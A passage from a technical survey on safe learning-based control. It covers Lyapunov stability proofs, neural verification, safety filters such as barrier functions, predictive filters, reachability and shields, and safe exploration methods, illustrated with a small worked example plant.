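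Finding a suitable $V$ is harder for most plants. *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) takes its candidate from reinforcement learning, using the total future cost $v(x)$ under the current policy. Without discounting, $v(x_k)$ is the cost $c_k$ of the present step plus $v(x_{k+1})$, so $v$ falls whenever $c_k$ is positive. With discounting, $v(x_{k+1}) = (v(x_k) - c_k)/\gamma$, which can be larger than $v(x_k)$, as it is under the unstable optimal policy above.

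### Designing for a model's error bars

One way to prove stability is to fit a linear model to measurements, estimate its error, and choose a controller that stabilises every plant within that error. Dean and colleagues did this for the linear quadratic regulator. In the small plant, if the factor 1.2 is only known to lie between 1.1 and 1.3, the rule $u = -0.9x$ multiplies the state by between 0.2 and 0.4 at each step. The band around zero widens from 0.14 to about 0.17.

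More data narrow the band again. Holding the state near 0.3 for 100 steps estimates the factor with a standard error of about 0.02 (see the section on simulators). If the estimate is 1.2, the 95% range is roughly 1.16 to 1.24 and the band is about 0.15. The guarantee then holds with 95% confidence instead of certainty.

With several states, showing that each plausible model is stable may not be enough. Suppose one model sets the first state to twice the second and the second to zero, while another sets the second state to twice the first and the first to zero. A plant that follows either model alone comes to rest within two steps, but a plant that alternates between them can go from (1, 0) to (0, 2) to (4, 0), doubling each time. If the dynamics can change during operation, as when a robot picks up loads, the engineer needs a single Lyapunov function that decreases under every model.

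This approach can handle the largest plants, because checking a function of the form $x^\top P x$ on a linear plant is a matrix calculation that is feasible for hundreds of states. But it assumes that the true dynamics are linear and lie within the error bars. It also usually produces a controller of the form $u = Kx$ rather than a neural network.

### Growing a certified region from data

Berkenkamp and colleagues' method does not require linear dynamics. It starts with a rough physical model, a Lyapunov function $V$, and a policy that stabilises the plant in some small region. A Gaussian process learns the model's errors, and the method certifies a state only if $V$ decreases even in the worst case within the error bar.

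Suppose the small plant is at 0.5, where $V = x^2$ is 0.25, and the model predicts a next state of 0.35. With an error bar of ±0.2, the next state could be 0.55, where $V$ is about 0.30, so the state fails the check. If more data shrink the error bar to ±0.1, $V$ at the next state is at most about 0.20, so the state passes.

In each round, the algorithm improves the policy and finds the largest $c$ for which all states with $V(x) \le c$ pass. It then considers the actions that should keep the plant inside the certified region and tries the one whose result is least certain. The new measurement reduces the uncertainty, so the region can grow.

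A computer can't check infinitely many states, so the algorithm checks a grid of them. At each grid point it requires $V$ to fall by more than $L\tau$, where $\tau$ is the greatest distance from any state to the nearest grid point and $L$ bounds how fast the change in $V$ varies from state to state. Close to the target, $V$ falls by less than this margin, so the check fails. For the small plant under $u = -0.9x$, with $\tau = 0.001$ and no disturbances, it fails within about 0.045 of zero. Halving that distance takes a grid four times as fine.

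The researchers tested the method on a simulated inverted pendulum, a rod that a motor must balance upright. The physical model had too low a mass and no friction. The policy was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. After 50 measurements, the certified region had grown and still lay inside the true region of attraction. The pendulum never fell during learning.

The proof assumes that the dynamics vary smoothly, that there are no disturbances, and that the error bars are wide enough. The experiment used error bars of two standard deviations because the width required by the theory was too cautious, so the stated confidence applies to each state separately, not to the whole region. The grid is also a serious limit, because with 100 points per state variable, a pendulum with two variables needs 10,000 checks and a plant with six needs a trillion.

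### Neural Lyapunov functions

Engineers can train a neural network $V$ to serve as a Lyapunov function, together with the policy, rather than starting with one. Training penalises both networks at sampled states where $V$ does not decrease, and an optimiser searches for further violations to train on. A solver then has to check the whole region, because $V$ could still rise at some state between the samples.

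Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train and verify controllers for plants with known dynamics. Training from random starting values often fails, so they first train the policy to imitate a linear quadratic regulator. Some of their Lyapunov networks are structured so that $V$ is positive away from the target whatever the parameters, so for these they only need to check that $V$ decreases.

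The check divides the region into cells and replaces the dynamics in each cell with linear upper and lower bounds. The solver then calculates an upper bound on the change in $V$. If this bound is negative, $V$ falls throughout the cell. The networks are made of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass on a positive one unchanged. The solver can therefore treat each unit as a switch, but the number of possible switch settings grows quickly with network size.

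The two test plants were a pendulum and a vehicle following a circular path, each with two states. The policies had 177 parameters and the neural Lyapunov functions had between 321 and 342. In 59 of 60 runs, the solver certified the starting region within the 15-minute limit. The best type of network certified on average 2.5 times the area that a simple quadratic function did on the pendulum, but on the vehicle the quadratic function certified 2.3 times as much as the best network. The pendulum was also easy to control, since its motor could produce about eight times the greatest torque that gravity exerted on it.

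These proofs leave out a small neighbourhood of the target, where the fall in $V$ is too small for the solver to confirm. They show that the plant gets close to the target but not that it converges exactly. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) gives a method that covers this neighbourhood too. Exact convergence is usually impossible for a plant with persistent disturbances.

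A bigger limitation is that the dynamics must be known. In *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks*, Wei, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) relax this by requiring $V$ to fall under every permitted disturbance once the state is more than some distance from the target. In the small plant with a factor of up to 1.3, that distance is the 0.17 found above. The permitted disturbance can depend on the state, so it can cover model errors that grow with distance from the target. Wei and colleagues tested the method on six simulated plants, including a drone that moves in a vertical plane.

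Another option is to design the controller from measurements. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a simulated three-state plant, an iron ball that a magnet holds in the air. The solver dReal confirmed the Lyapunov conditions over the chosen region.

### How large a plant can a solver handle?

The best evidence on size comes from Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*. They trained policies for plants with 2 to 12 states and applied the strongest check that was feasible for each. The dynamics were known in every case:

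| Plant | States | Strongest result | Solver time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum and three other simple plants | 2 | Proof that the plant reaches a small set around the target and stays there | 3 to 4 seconds |
| Pole balanced on a moving cart | 4 | The same | 21 hours |
| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 6 | Proof that the drone never leaves a certain set, but not that it converges | 58 hours |
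| Drone moving in three dimensions | 12 | More than a million sampled runs, all of which converged | No proof |

These times are already much shorter than dReal's, which ranged from about two minutes to eleven hours on the plants with two states. For the cart, dReal returned no answer.

For the 12-state drone, an optimiser could often still find states where $V$ failed to fall. If the researchers drew the starting states evenly from the set, a million successful runs show with 95% confidence that fewer than about three in a million starting states lead to failure. This is strong evidence about a simulated drone, but it does not rule out a small group of bad states. When Li and colleagues left out the final training stage of their method, all the sampled runs on the cart converged, but none of the controllers passed the formal check. Those controllers may still have been stable, because the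 fault could lie in the Lyapunov function.

Faster computers alone are unlikely to remove this limit. *Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) proves that verifying a Lyapunov function $V$ made of ReLU units is co-NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large case. Such a network divides the state space into regions, and $V$ is linear in each. A single layer of 100 units can create at most 5,051 regions with two state variables, but about 1.3 billion with six.

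Yarbrough and colleagues' program lists these regions and checks them in parallel. Within a region, $V$ is positive everywhere if it is positive at the corners, and its slope is constant, so the plant's dynamics are the only complicated part of the check. The program lists regions more than 150 times faster than competing tools and has proved some plants stable that other leading verifiers could not handle. This makes more cases practical to verify, but it does not stop the growth in the number of regions.

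Checks on sampled runs work for plants of any size, as Li and colleagues note, but they prove nothing about the states between the samples. *SCORE* (2026) uses extreme value theory, the statistics of rare extremes, to provide a statistical certificate for regions of attraction.

Many plants in earlier sections are far too complex for these proofs. Degrave and colleagues' tokamak policy, for example, used about 90 measurements. A proof for a policy that drives from camera images would also need equations for how each image depends on the state of the car and the road. Kushwaha and Biron also identify large numbers of states and incomplete observation as the main barriers to wider use.

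### Proving stability while the controller learns

Adaptive control, an older branch of control engineering, deals with controllers that update their estimate of the plant during operation. The Lyapunov function in these proofs usually includes the error in the estimate as well as the plant's state. Integral reinforcement learning applies similar methods to the total future cost $V$. Under a fixed policy, the fall in $V$ over an interval of length $T$ equals the cost during that interval:

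$$V(x(t-T)) - V(x(t)) = \int_{t-T}^{t} \text{cost}(x,u)\, d\tau$$

The learner can measure the state and the cost, so it can estimate $V$ from this equation without knowing how the plant moves when no control is applied. If $V$ is a weighted sum of nine chosen functions, each interval gives one equation for the nine weights. The equations determine the weights only if the plant's movement has been varied enough. The traditional condition, persistent excitation, requires this variation to continue throughout learning.

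The condition seems to conflict with the stability that the proof is meant to establish. Once a stable plant settles, it keeps producing the same equation, which adds no new information. The engineer has to add a probing signal to keep the plant moving, and this disturbs it while the controller still knows little about it. In a car or a power grid, this exploration could be unsafe.

The usual reply is that the plant has to move in varied ways only once, because the learner can store the data and reuse them. Vu (2026), in *Safety-Critical Koopman-MPC-Initialized Practical Fixed-Time Integral Reinforcement Learning*, proves stability under this weaker condition, called finite excitation. The design aims to bring the plant close to its target within a time that does not depend on the starting state. For an exact model and the settings in Vu's simulation, the calculated upper limit on that time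 is 12.5 seconds. The simulated plant, which had three states, settled in 4.6 to 5.1 seconds from five starting points without hitting any of the three spherical obstacles.

But storing data does not make it safe to collect. Vu's data came from 1,400 short intervals that started at randomly chosen states, with random inputs added to a simple control rule. A simulation can start the plant in any state, but a real plant has to be driven there by a controller that has not yet learned the dynamics. The learner also had a good deal of prior knowledge, since it was given the effect of the control inputs and modeled the unknown dynamics with exactly the six functions that appear in the simulated plant. The proof assumes that the state and the learned weights stay within fixed bounds during learning.

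Convergence also depended on the starting policy. Vu calculated the initial weights by fitting a model to the stored data and planning with it, and the plant converged from these weights in all five cases. It never converged when the initial weights were zero.

The objection is therefore strongest when the engineer has no controller to start from. If a rule already stabilizes every plausible plant, the engineer can treat the probing signal as an extra disturbance and calculate its effect in advance. For the small plant with a factor between 1.1 and 1.3, adding a probing signal of up to 0.03 to the rule $u = -0.9x$ widens the band around zero from 0.17 to about 0.22. The total control in that band is at most about 0.23, below the limit of 0.25.

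## Can a safety filter protect a system from its learning controller?

Most of the stability proofs in the previous section apply to a single policy, so a controller that keeps learning would need a new proof after every update. A safety filter avoids this by checking each action the learner proposes and replacing any that could take the plant out of the recoverable set. Because the filter is separate from the learner, engineers only have to prove that the filter works for any action it receives.

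The small plant from the first section follows $x_{k+1} = 1.2x_k + u_k + w_k$, with control of up to 0.25, disturbances of up to 0.1 and the recoverable set $|x| \le 0.75$. If the state is 0.6 and the learner proposes $u = +0.2$, the next state could be as high as $0.72 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 1.02$, outside the safe set. Staying within 0.75 under any disturbance requires $0.72 + u + 0.1 \le 0.75$, so $u$ can be at most −0.07. The filter therefore applies −0.07, the permitted action closest to the proposal.

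The filter still leaves the learner plenty of freedom. When the state is within 0.33 of zero, no action can carry the plant past 0.75 in one step, so the filter allows every action. It allows fewer actions as the state nears the edge, and at 0.75 it permits only a full push inwards.

### Four ways to build a filter

A **control barrier function** $h$ is positive inside the set that the plant must stay in and zero at its edge. The filter limits how fast $h$ may fall. Guerrier, Fouad and Beltrame (2024), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions and their application in Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual form for a plant that changes continuously as $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$. If the learner proposes $u_L$, the filter solves

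$$\min_u\; \tfrac12\,\|u-u_L\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\cdot\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big) \;\ge\; -\alpha\,h(x)$$

The left side of the constraint is the rate of change of $h$. The constraint allows $h to fall quickly far from the edge, but not to fall at all at the edge. Because the constraint is linear in $u$, the problem is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation that computers can solve in real time.

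For the small plant, an engineer could use $h = 0.75 - |x|$ and let $h$ fall by at most half at each step. At $x = 0.6$, $h$ is 0.15 and must stay at or above 0.075, so the filter applies −0.145 instead of −0.07, and the plant approaches the edge more gradually.

The hard part is finding a suitable $h$. The obvious choice for the small plant, $1 - |x|$, fails because it lets the plant reach states above 0.96, where even full control may not keep the next state within 1. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. They added a Lyapunov condition to the same optimisation so that the controller also steers the system towards a target. When the two conditions conflict, an engineer can let the optimiser relax the Lyapunov condition while still enforcing the barrier condition.

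A **predictive filter** does not need a formula for the whole recoverable set. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, look for a backup plan of $N$ steps that starts as close as possible to the learner's proposal:

$$\min_{u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \|u_L-u_0\| \quad \text{subject to} \quad x_{i+1}=f(x_i,u_i),\;\; x_i\in\mathcal{X},\;\; u_i\in\mathcal{U},\;\; x_N\in\mathcal{S}$$

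Here $\mathcal{X}$ is the safe set, $\mathcal{U}$ is the set of permitted actions, and $\mathcal{S}$ is a small terminal set in which a known controller can keep the plant safe forever. If a plan exists, the filter applies its first action. If not, the filter follows the remaining steps of the last successful plan, then switches to the terminal controller. When the model is uncertain, the filter surrounds the plan with a tube that contains the true path with a chosen probability, and tightens the constraints to leave room for the tube.

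In the small plant, $\mathcal{S}$ could be $|x| \le 0.25$, where the rule $u = -0.9x$ from the previous section works. If the backup plan pushes inwards at full strength and has ten steps to reach $\mathcal{S}$ after the learner's action, the filter must apply −0.15 at $x = 0.6$. With twenty steps it can apply −0.08, close to the ideal −0.07. With five steps, no first action leaves enough time to reach $\mathcal{S}$, so the filter has to continue an earlier plan. A longer plan gives the learner more freedom but takes more computing at every step.

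**Hamilton–Jacobi reachability** calculates the recoverable set in advance. *Timely Activation of Safety Filters via One-Step Reachability Expansion* (2026) describes it as a game between the control and the disturbance. Let $h(x)$ now be the distance to the edge of the safe set, negative outside it. The value $V(x)$ is the smallest such distance the plant will ever have if the control does its best and the disturbance its worst. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives the equation for $V$ without disturbances, and with them it becomes

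$$V(x) = \min\Big\{\,h(x),\; \max_u\,\min_w\, V\big(f(x,u,w)\big)\Big\}$$

A computer starts with $V = h$ and applies the formula repeatedly. The set of states with $V \ge 0$ shrinks to the recoverable set, as the edge moved from 1 towards 0.75 in the first section. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) describes a "least-restrictive" filter, which doesn't change the learner's actions until the plant is about to leave this set, and then applies the action with the highest $V$. At 0.6, the filter would replace +0.2 with a full push of −0.25.

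The method yields the largest possible recoverable set, but its computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as the tutorial *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017) explains. *Generating Formal Safety Assurances for High-Dimensional Reachability* (2022) puts the practical limit at about five state variables. Neural networks can approximate $V$ for larger systems, but the approximation alone does not prove safety.

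A **shield** in the original sense uses a model with finitely many states and a specification in temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events. One such rule is "after switching a line, leave it alone for three steps". An algorithm treats the model as a game against the environment and finds every state from which the environment could force a violation. The shield then blocks any action that could lead to one of these states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) introduced this approach to reinforcement learning. According to the paper, the main drawback is that the approach needs an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

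| Design | What the engineer must supply | Main computing cost | Size of plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control barrier function | Dynamics and a valid $h$ | A small optimisation at each step | Large, if someone can find $h$ |
| Predictive filter | Model with error bounds, terminal set and its controller | A longer optimisation at each step | Limited by the time available per step |
| Hamilton–Jacobi reachability | Dynamics and disturbance bounds | Calculating $V$ in advance for all states | About five states on a grid |
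| Shield from a discrete model | Finite model and logical specification | Solving the game in advance | About a million discrete states in the driving example below |

### Shielding with a learned model

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Recovery-based Shielding with Gaussian Process Dynamics Models* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a backup policy with dynamics learned from data. Before each action, Gaussian processes predict the result of taking that action and then following the backup policy. The learner may act only if the error bars stay in the safe set and end inside a smaller set where the backup policy can keep the plant forever. Otherwise the backup policy takes over. The risk over a whole run is at most the sum of the risks at each step, so a tolerance of one in 10,000 per step guarantees at least a 90% probability of staying safe over 1,000 steps.

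The researchers tested the method on ten simulated tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart, driving a weak car up a hill and steering around obstacles. The shielded policies had some violations early in training, while the Gaussian processes were still inaccurate, but none in any task by the end. The method earned the highest reward among the fully safe methods in seven tasks, but two of these were ties and several of the other leads were well within the margin of error. The comparison was also uneven, because two of the other shields had the exact dynamics and faced no disturbances, while CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO had no backup policy.

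Shielding greatly reduced reward in some tasks. When the cart had to move at a set speed while balancing the pole, the shielded policy received a reward of 31, compared with 152 for CPO, which was safe 98% of the time. On a hopping robot with 11 measured quantities, the shield intervened at every step, and the robot received the full reward for staying upright but none for moving forward. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to the backup controller and the small set of states in which it could guarantee safety.

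Speed is another obstacle. In a timing test on the pole, choosing an action with a 20-step recovery took about 1.7 seconds, far too long for a real pole. Simulating random recoveries instead would be even slower if the risk must be below one in 10,000, because showing this with 99% confidence would take about 46,000 simulated recoveries without a failure.

### Shields in driving simulators

In *Towards Responsible AI*, a thesis from Graz University of Technology, Cano Córdoba (2025) tested shields in two realistic driving simulators. In the first, CARLA, two cars approached a crossing without traffic lights. The model recorded each car's distance from the crossing in 2-metre steps and its speed in steps of 1 metre per second, which makes about 1.1 million states. Every half second, each car could accelerate, brake or coast. The model overestimated acceleration and underestimated braking so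 that its errors would be on the safe side.

The shield prevented a collision in every scenario tested, as did a similar shield for pedestrians at a crosswalk. Rounding errors occasionally took the car into states for which the shield had no safe strategy, but none led to a violation. The driver was a deliberately reckless version of CARLA's driving program, not a learned policy. This matters little for the guarantee, which covers any driver, but the experiment did not test how a shield affects learning.

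The second experiment did use reinforcement learning, for a policy that followed a planned path through a simulated car park. Avoiding every conceivable movement of a pedestrian would make a car extremely cautious, so this shield worked with probabilities. It allowed action $a$ in state $s$ if

$$P_{\max}(\text{no collision} \mid s, a) \;\ge\; \lambda\, P_{\max}(\text{no collision} \mid s)$$

Each side uses the best available choices after the present one, over a limited number of steps, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1. The best action always passes this test, so the shield always allows at least one action for a single pedestrian. But the threshold is relative to the best action, so if $\lambda$ is 0.9 and the best action avoids a collision only half the time, the shield also allows an action that avoids one 45% of the time.

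Cano Córdoba compared the shield with automatic emergency braking in 20 arrangements of pedestrians. With the shield, the car kept about the same average distance from pedestrians (4.1 metres against 4.2) and drove more smoothly. Average brake pedal pressure was 0.29 of full pressure with the shield and 0.39 with emergency braking, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was about a third lower with the shield. These figures varied so much between runs that some of the improvement may be due to chance. The car braked more with both systems together than with either alone.

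### Wrong models and faulty sensors

A filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model and measurements. In the small plant, a state of 0.6 is unrecoverable if the true factor is 1.3 rather than 1.2 (see the first section). A filter designed for 1.2 would apply −0.07 there, and the worst disturbance would take the plant to 0.81. Even with the correct factor, the plant can reach 0.81 if a faulty sensor reports a state of 0.65 as 0.6.

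Engineers can allow for errors of a known size. If the sensor may be wrong by 0.05, the filter should apply −0.13 at a reading of 0.6. Wabersich and Zeilinger (2021), in *Predictive control barrier functions*, note that even minor deviations from the model can make a predictive filter fail. To handle errors beyond the assumed size, they add a second optimisation that penalises constraint violations instead of forbidding them, so it always has a solution. It steers the plant back to states where the original filter works, but the plant may be unsafe in the meantime.

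Learning the model from data still requires prior knowledge. In *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026) build a shield from data, but their method needs an initial safe set and a known set of features that describe the dynamics.

### When no safe action is left

A filter must be more cautious when measurements are delayed. If the small plant's readings arrive one step late, the filter can predict the present state from the last reading and the last action, but only to within 0.1. When it predicts 0.6, the plant may already be at 0.7, so the filter must apply −0.19 instead of −0.07. A filter that ignored the delay could cause harm. Given a reading of 0.6, it might apply −0.07 when the plant had already moved to 0.75, and the next state could then be 0.93.

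Cano Córdoba measured the effect of delay with a robot that collected treasure on a grid while avoiding a child. Under a shield that gave it a list of safe actions in advance, the robot scored 50 points in 2,000 steps with no delay. With a delay of three steps, it scored 30, and interventions rose from 117 to 182. In the CARLA crossing, the same three-step delay raised the time needed to compute the shield from 1.5 seconds to 167 seconds.

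Separate constraints can also conflict. The car-park system used one shield for each pedestrian and allowed only the actions that every shield accepted. Avoiding one pedestrian might require braking while avoiding another required accelerating, and the system had no rule for that case. The conflict never arose in the tests because braking hard is nearly always safe at low speed, but it might not be safe on a motorway. An engineer can rule out such conflicts by calculating one recoverable set for all the constraints together, but the model then has to include every pedestrian and quickly becomes too large.

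Kushwaha and Biron list deadlock as another open problem for barrier functions. If an obstacle stands directly between a robot and its goal, the permitted action closest to "go forward" may be to stop, in which case the robot stays safe but never finishes its task.

### What filtering does to learning

A cautious filter can leave a learner with little to learn from. If the engineer treats the uncertainty about the factor 1.2 as an extra disturbance, as in the first section, the small plant's recoverable set shrinks to $|x| \le 0.25$. Even at $x = 0$, the filter then allows only actions between −0.05 and 0.05, a fifth of the full range. The hopping robot was an extreme case of this problem.

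But filtering can also help learning. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, the shielded learners did at least as well as the unshielded ones in every test, and better in most. Because the filter prevents crashes, the learner doesn't waste trials on them. Whether a filter helps or hinders learning seems to depend mainly on how many safe actions it blocks.

Suttle, Sharma and colleagues (2024) argue in *Sampling-based Safe Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that replacing actions after the learner has chosen them voids the learning algorithm's convergence guarantee. In the small plant at 0.6, for example, the filter changes proposals of 0.2, 0.1 and 0 all to −0.07, so the learner can't tell which was better. Many algorithms also use the probability with which the policy chose each action, and the filter changes those probabilities.

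Their remedy is to choose only among safe actions in the first place. If $C(x)$ is the set of safe actions in state $x$, the policy $\pi$ becomes

$$\pi^C(u \mid x) = \frac{\pi(u \mid x)}{\pi(C(x) \mid x)} \quad \text{for } u \in C(x), \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

At 0.6, $C(x)$ runs from −0.25 to −0.07. The program can draw actions from the original policy until one falls in this range, and the learning update accounts for the discarded draws. Suttle and colleagues prove that this restores the usual convergence guarantee. In simulation, their method also outperformed a filter-based one at flying a quadcopter past obstacles.

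The proof requires the engineer to know $C(x)$ everywhere, and $C(x)$ must never shrink to a single action. In the small plant, it shrinks to one at 0.75, where only −0.25 is safe. Keeping the plant within 0.7 would leave a narrow range of safe actions at the edge, from −0.25 to −0.24. The proof also assumes that the learner can reach any part of the safe set from any safe state, which may not hold if obstacles divide the set.

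*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) answers the theoretical objection for an ideal filter. The learner can treat the plant and the filter together as a new plant, in which a proposal of 0.2 at 0.6 has the effect of −0.07. If the filter is perfect and blocks no more than it must, learning converges to the same performance as optimising directly under the safety constraint, although it may still be slow where many proposals have the same effect. The paper's experiments had to use neural approximations of such a filter. On a simulated car, one of these significantly reduced violations during training, but without a formal guarantee.

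### Filters on real robots

Recent hardware tests involve robots too complex for exact reachability calculations, so researchers learn the filter or use it only during training. *FAITH* (2026) tested a learned filter on a robot that had to stay out of a forbidden region when someone pushed it. After moderate pushes, the robot kept its balance. When a push was too hard for the robot to both stay upright and avoid the region, the filter made it fall away from the region while protecting its head and hands.

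The same paper found that a policy trained without the filter in place earned less reward, because it had not adapted to the corrections. Safety also fell slightly, possibly because such a policy proposed more unsafe actions, which filled the stored data and made a good filter harder to learn. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and in operation, so that the policy learns strategies that rarely trigger it.

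*CBF-RL* (2025) aims to train a policy that no longer needs the filter. During training in simulation, a barrier function corrects unsafe actions, and an extra reward term encourages the policy to avoid needing corrections. The trained policies ran on a Unitree G1 humanoid robot without further training. The robot avoided obstacles and climbed stairs under commands that would have made ordinary policies fail. Running such a policy without the filter reduces computation on the robot but gives up the filter's guarantee, because nothing checks the policy's actions in situations that the training did not cover.

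## Can a controller explore safely while it learns?

A safety filter needs a model of the plant with error bounds, and wide bounds leave the learner little freedom. A controller can narrow the bounds by gathering data, but it must gather the data safely. The usual approach is to start in a small region that is safe under every plausible model, then expand it as data rule out the worst models.

### Learning one unknown number

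Suppose the small plant from the first section follows $x_{k+1} = a x_k + u_k + w_k$, and the engineer knows only that $a$ lies between 1.1 and 1.3. The true value is still 1.2, the control limit 0.25 and the largest disturbance 0.1. If $a$ is at most $\bar a$, the edge calculation gives the recoverable set

$$|x| \le \frac{0.15}{\bar a - 1}$$

This is 0.5 when the upper bound is 1.3, 0.6 when it is 1.25, and 0.75 when it is 1.2. If data lower the bound, the controller may therefore move in a larger region.

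After each step, the controller can estimate $a$ as $(x_{k+1}-u_k)/x_k$, which differs from $a$ by $w_k/x_k$. One step therefore determines $a$ only to within $0.1/|x_k|$, which is ±0.2 when $|x_k|=0.5$ and ±1 when $|x_k|=0.1$. The states nearest the edge are the most informative, but mistakes there are also the most dangerous.

A single measurement lowers the bound to 1.25 only if the disturbance pushes inwards at nearly full strength. If disturbances are spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the probability of this is $x/4$, or 12.5% at 0.5 and 2.5% at 0.1. The controller can't keep the plant at the edge, 0.5, because it must push inwards at full strength there in case $a$ is 1.3. Since $a$ is really 1.2, the plant lands between 0.25 and 0.45. A controller that always lets the plant go as far out as safety allows keeps it at about 0.36 on average, and needs about 11 steps to lower the bound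 to 1.25. The average state then moves out to about 0.48, where measurements are more informative.

The disturbance never exceeds 0.1, so the interval for $a$ always contains the true value and the plant stays safe throughout. Most of the theory for real plants assumes Gaussian noise, which has no upper limit, so its guarantees hold only with high probability.

### Tuning a few settings safely

Safe Bayesian optimisation applies this idea to a controller's settings. SafeOpt, a method from 2015, uses a Gaussian process to predict how well and how safely each setting will work. It tests only settings that are acceptable even at the pessimistic end of the prediction's error bar.

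For example, suppose a robot arm may overshoot its target by at most 10 mm, and the overshoot changes by at most 20 mm per unit of gain (how strongly the controller reacts to an error). If a gain of 1.0 gives an overshoot of 4 mm, every gain up to 1.3 is safe to try. If a test at 1.3 then gives 6 mm, the safe range extends to 1.5.

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2025) reports that such methods have learned quickly and safely on real systems, but notes that keeping an explicit list of safe settings restricts them to controllers with few parameters, such as PID controllers. With 100 values per parameter, the three gains of a PID controller make a million combinations, and even a small neural network has hundreds of parameters.

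### Optimism about reward, pessimism about safety

Reinforcement learning can avoid such a list by learning the dynamics instead. A Gaussian process fitted to the data so far gives a prediction $\mu$ and an error bar $\sigma$ for every state and action. The plausible models are those that stay within $\beta$ error bars of the prediction:

$$\mathcal{F} = \{\, f : |f(x,u)-\mu(x,u)| \le \beta\,\sigma(x,u) \text{ for all } x, u \,\}$$

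The controller is pessimistic about safety, so its policy must meet the cost limit under the worst model in $\mathcal{F}$. It is optimistic about reward, so it assumes that uncertain actions will give the best result a plausible model predicts, and this leads it to try them.

A controller that explores only through optimism about reward may never enlarge its safe region. Suppose the reward in the small plant is 1 per step when the state is near zero, nothing from there to 0.5, and 10 beyond 0.55. While the controller must stay within 0.5, it gets the most reward near zero, where measurements hardly narrow the range for $a$. To reach the larger reward, it first has to spend time near the edge of the safe region, where it gets no reward but can learn more about $a$.

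ActSafe therefore learns in two stages. For a fixed number of episodes, it ignores the task and chooses the policy expected to pass through the most uncertain states:

$$\max_{\pi}\,\max_{f\in\mathcal{F}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi,f}\Big[\sum_k \|\sigma(x_k,u_k)\|\Big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{f\in\mathcal{F}} J_c(\pi,f)\le d$$

Here $J_c$ is the expected cost of an episode and $d$ is the limit on that cost. In the second stage, the method maximises reward under the same constraint.

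As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every policy the method runs meets the cost limit. After enough episodes, the final policy is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best that the method can reach safely. The proof assumes Gaussian noise, at least one policy that is safe from the start, and dynamics whose irregularity stays below a known bound. The number of episodes in the theorem can be very large, since doubling the length of an episode multiplies that number by at least 64.

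The experiments needed far fewer episodes, but they were all in simulation. ActSafe explored a pendulum and a pole on a cart for ten episodes each without any safety violations. A version that relied on the model's average prediction was unsafe on both. Because ActSafe is pessimistic, its final policies earned less reward than those of the unsafe methods.

For robots that steer by camera, As and colleagues built a version of ActSafe that uses neural networks instead of Gaussian processes. The networks started with random weights, so the robot first collected 200,000 steps of data without any penalty for unsafe behaviour. At ten steps a second, this would take a real robot about five and a half hours, during which it would need some other protection. After that, ActSafe exceeded the cost limit much less than the methods it was compared with.

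### Falling back on a cautious policy

Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, avoid a separate exploration stage. Their method, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy that is safe but earns little, for example one trained in a simulator. At each step, a second policy that is still learning proposes an action. SOOPER carries it out only if

$$\sum_{i<k}\gamma^i c_i + \gamma^k\, Q(x_k,u_k) < d$$

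The first term is the cost so far in the episode. $Q$ is a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking the action and then following the cautious policy. It is the cost the average model predicts plus a penalty for uncertainty along the way.

Ignoring discounting, suppose the cost limit is 10, the episode has accumulated a cost of 4 so far, and the model predicts a further cost of 3. If the penalty is 4, the total is 11, which is above the limit, so the cautious policy takes over. Once more data have reduced the penalty to 2, the total is 9 and the action can go ahead.

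The second policy trains in the learned model, where a run ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The final reward is a pessimistic estimate of what the cautious policy would earn from that point, so the second policy learns to avoid takeovers if it can do better itself. In the simulated tests, takeovers became rarer during training. Without this feature, costs stayed high. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages exploration while the policy learns the task.

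Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the cost limit holds in every episode and the total regret over $N$ episodes is at most of order $\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}$, where $\Gamma$ measures how much the controller can learn about the dynamics in $N$ episodes. Average regret per episode is therefore guaranteed to fall to zero only if $\Gamma$ grows more slowly than about $N^{1/7}$, which requires quite smooth dynamics.

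The proof also assumes that, from every state, the cautious policy's cost is no higher than that of the best permitted policy. This is a strong condition, because exploration can take the plant to states that the cautious policy would never have entered. For instance, a policy that always drives slowly may be poor at recovering from a fast skid.

The researchers tested SOOPER on a small remote-controlled race car, controlled at 60 steps a second, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cautious policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, the learned policy earned about twice the reward of the cautious one, and the measured cost stayed within its limit throughout training. The method also worked when the cautious policy came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, collected in roughly ten minutes.

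A better fallback can also speed up learning. In a simulated navigation task, SOOPER learned faster than a method whose fallback only braked, and both stayed within the cost limit.

### Checking a sample of possible plants

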